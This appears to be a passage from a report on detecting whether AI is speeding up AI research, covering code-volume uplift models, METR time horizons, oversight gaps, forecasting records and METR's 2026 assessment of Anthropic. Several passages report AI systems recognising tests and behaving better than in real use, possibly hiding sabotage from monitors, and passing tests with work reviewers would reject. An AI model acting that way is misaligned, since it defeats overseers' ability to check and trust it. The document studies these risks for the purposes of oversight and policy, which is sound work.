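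This is probably the best published measure of automation inside an AI company, because it covers many kinds of work and the company can repeat it every month. But it is easy to read too much into the rise. The index counts work that crosses the line between "collaborates" and "leads". If much of the work was already close to that line in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a quarter of it across. The full spread of ratings for each month would show whether that happened. Claude is also rating work that Claude did, and if its ratings were one point too high, all the work that should be rated "collaborates" would be rated "leads".

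Epoch AI acknowledges that a list of human tasks has a further weakness, because AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like a human researcher's job. Some tasks might disappear. For example, researchers write memos to share findings with colleagues, but AI systems may share results in other ways. A company could then rate every task on the list accurately and still miss the most important change.

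### What the volume of code can prove

In the second quarter of 2026, code contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Merging code means adding it to the shared program once it has passed review. The increase shows that AI has transformed how the company writes software, but it doesn't show how much faster research goes.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work this out in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, a note from July 2026 with which some colleagues disagree. In the simplest version of the calculation,

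U = M^β

where U is the uplift, M is how many times more code researchers produce, and β is the share of their time that they used to spend coding. If β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The eightfold rise in code suggests that researchers have found new uses for it. If each piece of research still needed a fixed amount of code, faster coding could at most double the output of a researcher who used to spend half the week on it. They would put the saved hours into their other work and need at most twice as much code. With new uses, a researcher might, for instance, run twenty quick checks where they once thought hard about which two to run.

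How far extra code can stand in for other work is unknown. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is low when two inputs are useful only together and high when one can replace the other. Kwa's general model has two equations, in which g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Given M = 8 and β = 0.5, each value of σ implies a particular coding speed-up, a particular division of the working week and a particular uplift. (At σ = 1 the equations reduce to the simple formula.)

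| Elasticity σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how useful extra code is. If it is not much use, people must be producing it extremely fast to produce so much, which frees time for other work. If it is very useful, they must be spending nearly all their time on it, so the speed-up per hour need not be large. Records of how researchers spend their time could show which case is closer to the truth.

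There are good reasons to think 2.8 is too high. AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In a METR trial with open-source programmers in early 2025, code was 1.2 to 2.6 times as long on tasks that allowed AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. AI may also help most with unimportant code. After adjusting for both, Kwa estimates an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. The model also assumes that researchers spend their time where it helps research most, but some may be writing programs because it has become fun.

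A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the objection more strongly, guessing that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of little value. Kwa replies that people would not generate so much of this code if they gained nothing from it, and that AI's help with work other than coding would raise the figure. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5.

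The uplift in the table varies so little with σ only because the eightfold rise in code output is close to e², or about 7.4, which explains the title of Kwa's note. If code output rose twentyfold instead, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 if σ is 0.5 and 6 if σ is 2. As AI writes more code, the estimate depends more on what the extra code is worth.

Even a reliable figure for uplift would not be enough to work out how much faster AI progresses, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed of progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. An uplift of 2.8 would then make progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of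 about 5 for the uplift needed to double it. Anthropic's estimate implied something like 40, which the same post describes as very hard to believe. These disagreements are larger than any uncertainty about how much code there is.

### How able the models are, and how fast they improve

METR's time horizon measures how long a task an AI model can complete, based on how long the task takes people. METR hired programmers and timed them on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, one task was to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. It took people about eight hours. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A stricter version uses 80% and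 gives much shorter time horizons.

The method is useful because it puts very different models on one scale. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, managed tasks that take people about two seconds, while GPT-5 managed ones that take about three hours, or 5,400 times as long. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. That raises its yearly growth from a little over threefold to eightfold. Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024 and finds a smaller speedup of 40%, which would mean doubling every five months.

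A model with a horizon of three hours cannot necessarily replace a person for three hours, because the tasks come with clear tests of success, and passing a test is easier than producing work that colleagues would accept. METR's *Notes* summarise a study from March 2026 in which the people who maintain the programs in SWE-bench would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI agents' solutions that passed the tests. The method also runs out of tasks, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming more difficult.

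A capabilities index draws on more kinds of test. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. To check whether such changes were real, it fitted several curves to each of four measures and compared how well the curves predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures, including the index and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration.

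The likely cause was the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI reports that since the first ones appeared in September 2024, the top score on the index has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. So the sign that most directly tracks the pace of AI moved sharply while AI did little of the research, because people had found a better method. A government that relied on the index alone would have raised a false alarm in 2024. The same doubt applies to later accelerations, such as the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic.

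Companies can also watch a model improve before it has taken any of these tests. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often convert loss into "perplexity". A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI published its record of falling loss since GPT-3.5 in November 2026, and Anthropic published its own in December. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so it gives earlier warning than a benchmark. But pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write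 code. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to that stage, so a government that watched only loss could have missed most of the 2024 acceleration.

Tests of research judgement may give the best early warning, because choosing what to try next is among the last things that people still do better than AI. The Next Web describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude had to pick the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Research consists largely of such choices, but choosing one step well is easier than keeping a project on course for months.

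Better judgement about which experiments to run would loosen one of the main limits on the feedback loop, because experiments use so much computing power. But in the experiment that Salvaggio describes, AI agents persisted with approaches that had obviously failed, which suggests poor judgement. Those agents had to handle everything themselves, including the engineering, so models may choose well when that is their only task but badly when they are deep in a project.

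GovAI's list includes a comparison that would help to settle this, in which researchers would give the same tasks to people alone, AI alone and the two together. As long as the mixed teams do best, people still contribute something. If AI alone began to match the mixed teams on a wide range of tasks, a company could remove people from the work without slowing down. Such trials are expensive because skilled researchers charge a lot for their time. In a simpler test in November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

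### How well people keep watch

Signs of weak oversight show whether anyone would be in control if progress sped up, not whether it is speeding up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap, because AI produces more work than people can check and people lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Automation can also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave extensive records of what they do and can be monitored constantly, which would be unacceptable with staff.

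The most direct measure of the gap is the rate of defects in AI-produced work. A company would take a random sample of this work, such as code changes or analyses of experiments, and record what kind of review each item had, what defects were found, how serious they were and whether anyone found them before the work went into use. If defects became more common while the amount of review stayed the same, the work would need more checking. This measure lags, since some mistakes take months to surface. It works better for code than for research findings, where experts can disagree about what counts as a mistake.

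A list of what AI systems may do without approval changes before their routine work does, because a company has to decide to let AI launch large training runs on its own before AI can do so routinely. Such lists already exist in some form wherever agents have access to company systems, so reporting them would take little work. But they don't show how people behave in practice, and a rule that a person must approve each run provides little oversight if that person approves everything within seconds.

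Companies can also test their monitoring by instructing an AI system to spoil an experiment or hide a weakness in code, then counting how often the monitoring catches it. This doesn't show whether the system would sabotage work unprompted. Records of real incidents provide some evidence of this, though a low count may only mean that systems hide their sabotage well, and a rising count may mean that detection has improved.

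Tests of how AI systems behave when nobody has told them to misbehave have a different weakness, which is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than it does in actual use. In a November 2026 study that METR published, Uzay Girit and two colleagues examined 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake.

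### Signs visible from outside

If AI were speeding up research in general, discoveries should be arriving faster. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR plotted every public record of discoveries they could find and looked for changes in the slope. The discovery of security flaws in software had accelerated sharply. Mathematical discovery had also accelerated somewhat, though it is harder to measure objectively. Optimisations, which are better solutions to well-defined computing problems, showed no dramatic change.

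Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of security flaws after Claude Mythos appeared, which fits what is known about the models.

For the AI transition, though, optimisations are the most informative of the three, because making algorithms more efficient is a large part of AI research. But Cunningham and Rush could count only public discoveries, and companies have strong reason to keep their most useful improvements secret. A lack of public discoveries is therefore weak evidence that companies aren't finding improvements internally.

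Ordinary academic research showed even less sign of acceleration. James Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) analysed papers from a large online archive in June. The papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and mathematical papers had no fewer errors. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more co-authors. The fastest growth was in papers about AI. This analysis was well suited to detecting a general acceleration, but it would miss one confined to a few companies that publish little.

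Revenue is a later but more reliable sign, since customers pay for AI only if they expect to benefit from it. Epoch AI has called the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI "AI's most important number". Revenue also pays for the chips needed for the next models, so it is partly an input. It is an imperfect measure because it depends on prices and competition as well as on what the models can do. A price war could hold revenue flat while abilities rose, and a company that kept its best model for its own research would earn nothing from it directly.

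The last signs to appear are in statistics for the whole economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether the economy is nearing a "singularity", a point after which growth accelerates without any obvious limit. The tests depend on whether computers can replace other inputs or only work alongside them. When something that can replace other things becomes cheaper, people buy so much more of it that its share of spending grows. If it cannot replace much else, its share shrinks, as happened with artificial light. Nordhaus therefore looked at whether computers and software make up a growing share of capital, whether capital takes a growing share of income and whether productivity growth is accelerating. Taken together, the results suggested that a singularity was not near.

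That conclusion rests on data from before today's AI, and the tests would probably be slow to detect a change. They also depend on national accounts that miss part of the AI industry's output. In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that American economic growth is about 0.3 percentage points higher than official figures show, because the statistics leave out value created by companies, above all Nvidia, that design chips and have them made elsewhere. In an economy that usually grows by two or three per cent a year, an error of that size could hide the early stages of an acceleration.

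## Why the signs are hard to recognise in time

A sign's lead time is the time between when people recognise it and when it is too late to act on it. Some writers expect the lead time for signs of advanced AI to be close to zero, because people will keep arguing about the evidence until the change has happened.

### The missing fire alarm

In 1993 Vinge listed symptoms that should appear before machines surpass human intelligence. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, until the long-predicted mass unemployment arrived. Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would quickly become commonplace, which would presumably make the other symptoms seem less remarkable. Vinge still expected the event itself to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters.

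Vinge also predicted that if the singularity was not coming, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. Processor clock speeds did stop climbing at about that time. But manufacturers kept adding computing power in other ways, above all by making chips do many calculations at once, and AI now runs on chips of that kind. Someone checking for Vinge's sign in 2005 could easily have mistaken the stall in clock speeds for the levelling off he described.

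The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, turned this worry into an argument about how groups behave. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People often won't act on a danger until they know that others see it too.
2. A fire alarm gives them that shared knowledge. Smoke does not, because people can explain it away.
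3. Every sign of AGI, short of AGI itself, will be like smoke. Someone can always reply that the task was easier than it looked.
4. Experts will not settle the matter, because they judge by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier feels hard until the very end.
5. So there will be no moment, before it is too late, when everyone knows that the time to act has come.

The claim about groups rests on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Among students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

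Yudkowsky supports the claim about experts with historical cases. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. These cases are hand-picked, and plenty of people who called a technology distant were right. Yudkowsky argues that a technology feels the same to the people involved whether it is distant or close. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing that AI would definitely not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists offered tentative answers.

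The premise that every sign will be open to dispute is the hardest to establish. Yudkowsky supports it with examples such as chess. When a computer beat the world champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess needs less general intelligence than they had thought. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, AI has since passed other proposed alarms, including Go and the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and few people took any of them to mean that AGI was imminent. These examples support the premise well, but they don't prove that no sign could ever be clear.

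One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If so, a government could create its own alarm by choosing a somewhat arbitrary sign and rehearsing what to do when it appears.

Embarrassment now seems to matter less than Yudkowsky expected. In July's joint statement, economists said publicly that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's essay, because he allowed that such talk might become respectable "very soon before the end", but that exception makes the essay hard to test.

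The prediction that people would keep arguing about the evidence has held up better. In early November 2026 METR estimated that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, although researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine evidence that often had several plausible readings. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, while the company had told investors that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Two weeks later Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test scores exaggerate what AI does in real work. Estimates based on those scores imply that AI can reliably complete tasks 33 to 41 times as long as those it completes inside the two companies.

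### Canaries

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone were more hopeful in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Their method starts with an outcome to watch for, such as AI that matches people at most tasks. Experts name the milestones that would lead to it, and the researchers draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to those it would help bring about. A milestone with many outgoing arrows makes a good canary because reaching it would make many others easier to reach.

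This has an advantage over asking experts for dates, because two experts who draw different arrows have found a specific question they can investigate. If one had just said "ten years" and the other "fifty years", they might have nothing more to discuss.

The milestones themselves have turned out to be hard to recognise. Cremer and Whittlestone used flexible memory and symbol-like representations (abstract concepts that a system can reuse in new situations) as examples. It is hard to name the month in which AI systems acquired either, and researchers could reasonably disagree about whether they have. This makes these milestones harder to use as warnings than a canary in a mine, whose death anyone can recognise.

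A map of expected AI progress can also omit developments that turn out to be important. Reasoning models drove the acceleration of 2024, and nobody could have foreseen it from a map that left them out. Narrower milestones, such as the research tasks on Epoch AI's list, work better because a company can check each one every month, though the list also depends on expert judgement.

### People misjudge how much AI helps them

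People who use AI can be badly wrong about whether it speeds up their work, so asking them is the easiest way to find out whether AI speeds up research, but not a reliable one. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24% and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

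The programmers mostly used models from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today. Their misjudgement is more troubling, because just after finishing the work they were off by almost 40 percentage points and wrong about whether AI had helped them at all.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The trial failed mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled it out. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Other participants worked on something else while their AI agents ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

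The ten programmers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range of 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a range of 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger because the people and tasks missing from the trial are likely to be the ones AI helps most, so the trial became less reliable as AI became more useful.

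Surveys are cheaper, and they don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median response was that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Both figures could be right, because a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate data display that would once have taken far too long but that the project hardly needs.

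METR had reasons to think that even the lower figures were too high. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR recommends that AI companies ask how much AI increases the value of work rather than its speed, and that they ask managers rather than the people doing the work. This would probably make the estimates more accurate, but METR knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that compared people's beliefs about AI's effect on their work with their own measured results. Nobody can therefore say how much to subtract from a figure such as the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported.

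### Tests stop working as models improve

Tests don't depend on anyone's impressions, but each one is informative for only a short time. At first, a test may be too hard to distinguish a model that is slightly too weak from one that is far too weak, because both score 0%. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, models then go from 0% to saturating the test so quickly that individual benchmarks cannot show whether progress is speeding up in the long run.

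In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The best model scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and later models gained only a few more points. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a perfect model could hardly score above 93%.

METR's time horizons become unreliable in a different way, because once a model solves the hardest tasks, METR can no longer put a firm upper limit on its ability. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the true figure could have been between 5 and 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to eight hours or to 20. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months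 was real or a statistical artefact.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Paying one programmer to complete a 160-hour task, so that METR knows how long it takes, would cost at least $8,000, and few good programmers can spare a month. METR had already enlarged its set of tasks once when its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

In November Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks, whose length METR estimated, and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks come closer to the judgement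 that research requires, but experts have to mark them, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement.

AI kept improving exponentially at some tasks that a computer can mark, so an acceleration might be real in programming and mathematics but absent elsewhere. Epoch AI warns that this may be true of the acceleration it found in 2024, because the three measures that showed it mostly cover those two subjects. Companies had deliberately trained their models for both.

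Even a good test may not show how fast AI is improving. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that a benchmark can rank models correctly without showing how much better one is than another. A small rise in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

### Late evidence and gamed measures

Outsiders also get their evidence late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a measurement may appear some time after a model's release, or never. The models that companies use internally can also be stronger than any they have released, and including them changes the apparent trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that scores from unreleased models rule out a reassuring story that the public models alone could support, in which Anthropic's progress jumped once,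 with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

Once a measure has consequences, people have a reason to influence it. Suppose a law restricted any company whose AI leads more than half of its research. A company could avoid the restriction by keeping a person nominally in charge of more tasks, so that AI only "collaborates" on them. The same company might exaggerate AI's role to impress investors. To pass emissions tests, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly whenever they detected one. AI models may behave differently during tests even without being programmed to, since recent models increasingly recognise when their behaviour is being tested.

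A company can also rely on judges who have a stake in the answer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how Anthropic asked its own researchers whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. They may well have been right, but a yes would have meant stricter safeguards for their employer.

### How long a change takes to show up

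Even an unbiased test takes time to reveal a change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capabilities index has long risen by 1 point a month. Testers publish one score a month, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 3 points. The pace then doubles to 2 points a month.

Analysts fit a straight line to the scores since the change. They then check whether its slope differs from the old one by more than two standard errors, a common test of whether a difference is more than chance. With n monthly scores, the standard error of the slope is

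3 / √(n(n² − 1) / 12)

| Months since the change | Standard error of the slope | Size of the change, in standard errors | Progress made, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.34 | 0.7 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 12 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 11 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 22 |

The change exceeds two standard errors after about eight months, by which time AI has made as much progress as it would have made in sixteen months at the old pace. Even then, the analysts would miss the change more than 40% of the time because of random error. They would have to wait eleven months for a 90% chance of detecting it. Halving the error or testing four times as often would only cut the eight months to about five.

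The calculation assumes that the analysts know when the pace changed, which they normally would not. On the other hand, a pace that kept rising would show up sooner than a single doubling, but it would also leave less time to respond. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, progress goes from 2.3 times to 11 times its starting pace in under seven months.

The delay at Anthropic was similar. METR compared progress since October 2025 with the earlier pace and published its estimate in November 2026, about a year after progress sped up. Lee's doubts in April were reasonable given the evidence at the time, but METR's later result suggests that the acceleration was probably real, at least at Anthropic.

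### What an alarm is worth

Governments could act sooner by accepting weaker evidence, but they would then have more false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials see a 5% chance that the transition is starting in each of 1,000 situations, and that it is starting in 50 of them. An alarm that catches 80% of real starts goes off in 40 of those 50. If it also goes off in 10% of the other 950, that adds 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, so when an alarm goes off, the probability that the transition is starting rises from 5% to about 30%.

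The alarm is still useful, because it raises officials' estimate of the probability of a transition about sixfold. But it won't bring people who started with different estimates into agreement. Someone who started at 1% would now be at about 7%, and someone who started at 20% would be at 67%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, which helps to explain why people can keep disagreeing about early signs even when nobody is being stubborn.

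A second alarm with the same accuracy would raise that probability from 30% to about 77% if its errors were independent of the first alarm's. Measures of AI progress rarely meet that condition. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, three of Epoch AI's four measures accelerated together, and a government that counted them as three independent alarms would have been far too confident.

Each warning sign also has a plausible innocent explanation. *METR time horizons*, a post from early 2026, acknowledged that time horizons were growing faster than before but expected a slower pace by 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so once it made up a large share of their computing budgets. Someone who accepted this explanation had a good reason to wait.

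### How forecasters have done

Expert forecasters may not make up for late measurements, because their recent record is poor. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected more progress than most people. He still predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, would be 32% at the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

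Specialists in the pace of AI research also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In November, METR estimated an overall speedup at Anthropic of about 2 (range 1.3 to 3) and attributed most of it to AI. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Yet Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, so some of the experts surprised in November had probably overlooked or discounted it.

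Some forecasts went out of date within weeks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra already considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has been among the most bullish groups, but its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the speedup at Anthropic as "very unexpected". The most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. They now all think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

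A government that had waited for forecasters to agree would thus have acted late. The next error may go the other way, however. Good's forecast was too early, and forecasters who have just been proved wrong may overcorrect.

Experts can also accept the same surprising result but disagree about what it means. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's estimate as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but saw only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow, because a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

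### Lessons from military warning

American intelligence agencies had a similar problem in the Cold War, when they tried to detect preparations for a surprise Soviet attack. Patton's article *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, which the CIA released in 1995, describes their method. They listed "indicators", the major steps that the Soviet Union would have to take before it was ready for war. An "indication" was evidence that it had taken one of these steps. For AI, an indicator might be a company letting AI launch large training runs on its own, and an indication might be a change in the company's list of what AI may do without approval.

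The analysts grouped the indicators by stage. Some were long-range preparations that did not commit anyone to war, while others were so urgent and costly that they made little sense except as preparation for war. When the analysts found one indicator, they looked for the others that should accompany it. Small details, such as fire engines missing from their usual stations in Moscow, could help confirm a suspicion. The warnings ranged from an expression of unease, to a statement that war might be close if certain further things happened, to a statement that an attack was coming.

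The lists often went out of date quickly, and the analysts had no satisfactory list for missiles, which were then new. They could also see that an army was ready to attack without knowing whether its leaders had decided to. Some people wanted a machine that would combine all the evidence into a single "temperature" reading. Patton was wary because the evidence was uncertain, and how much weight to give each piece was even more uncertain. The same objection applies to any single score for how close the AI transition is.

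In one respect, AI companies are easier to watch than the Soviet army was, because governments can require them to hand over records. But the analysts who watched the Soviet army for signs of war could study how earlier wars had begun, and nobody has seen an AI transition before.

The agencies also benefited from routine. A committee of senior officers from the main agencies met every week to argue over the evidence and agree on a conclusion. Patton calls the procedure "sometimes ponderous", but with this practice the agencies could send the White House a joint conclusion in less than an hour during a crisis. Working together also discouraged any one agency from raising false alarms.

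An accurate warning can still fail. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) separates three requirements for success: analysts have to understand the threat in time, the warning has to reach the right people, and those people have to be willing to listen. Ikani examined warnings about COVID-19 in Britain, Russian interference in the 2016 American election and Russia's annexation of Crimea, and found that performance often varied widely across the three requirements. Leaders may ignore a warning because they are too busy, distrust the source or have political reasons to do so, and better tests of AI would not fix that.

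### Acting before anyone is certain

Even if the fire-alarm argument is right, it shows only that agreement will come late, and governments can act before then. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Anyone who preferred to wait should at least have a schedule of what to do and when. For AI, thresholds fixed in advance could serve as that schedule.

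Whether to act on an uncertain sign depends on a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the transition is starting. Let B be the harm that acting now, rather than later, would prevent if it is, and let C be the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting now is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

In the illustration above, there were 95 false alarms for every 40 real ones, so acting on an alarm is worthwhile if B is more than about 2.4 times C. Some measures are worthwhile even when there is no alarm, because there is still about a 1.2% chance that the transition is starting. That is enough to justify a measure if its B is more than about 86 times its C. Requiring companies to report a few figures that they already collect might well qualify. A halt to AI research would have a far higher C, because it would also delay the benefits of AI.

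Estimating B is the difficult part. It has to allow for the chance that the action won't work, and it includes only the harm that a later response could not prevent. If another three months of data would settle the question and nothing irreversible could happen in the meantime, B is small and waiting is sensible. B is much larger if those three months would bring six months of progress or more. C also includes lost credibility, since officials who have responded to several false alarms may ignore a real one. Two people who agree that the probability is 30% can therefore disagree about whether to slow AI down if one expects a slowdown to prevent a disaster and the other expects it mainly to delay useful research.

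## Whether the transition has begun: the evidence of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had in 2024 and most of 2025, and AI's own work was probably the main reason. The best evidence is METR's assessment of 5 November. But Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own, and nobody has shown that the acceleration at Anthropic can sustain itself.

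### What METR examined

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models and included Anthropic's forecasts for a future one. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

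Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but readers can't check the evidence that was removed.

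METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

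Anthropic had a stake in the findings too. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. While METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive also called for the industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid progress could impress investors and support that call, so it matters that an outside group drew the conclusions, even though Anthropic supplied the data.

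### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR staff involved held this view, which suggests that some were less sure.

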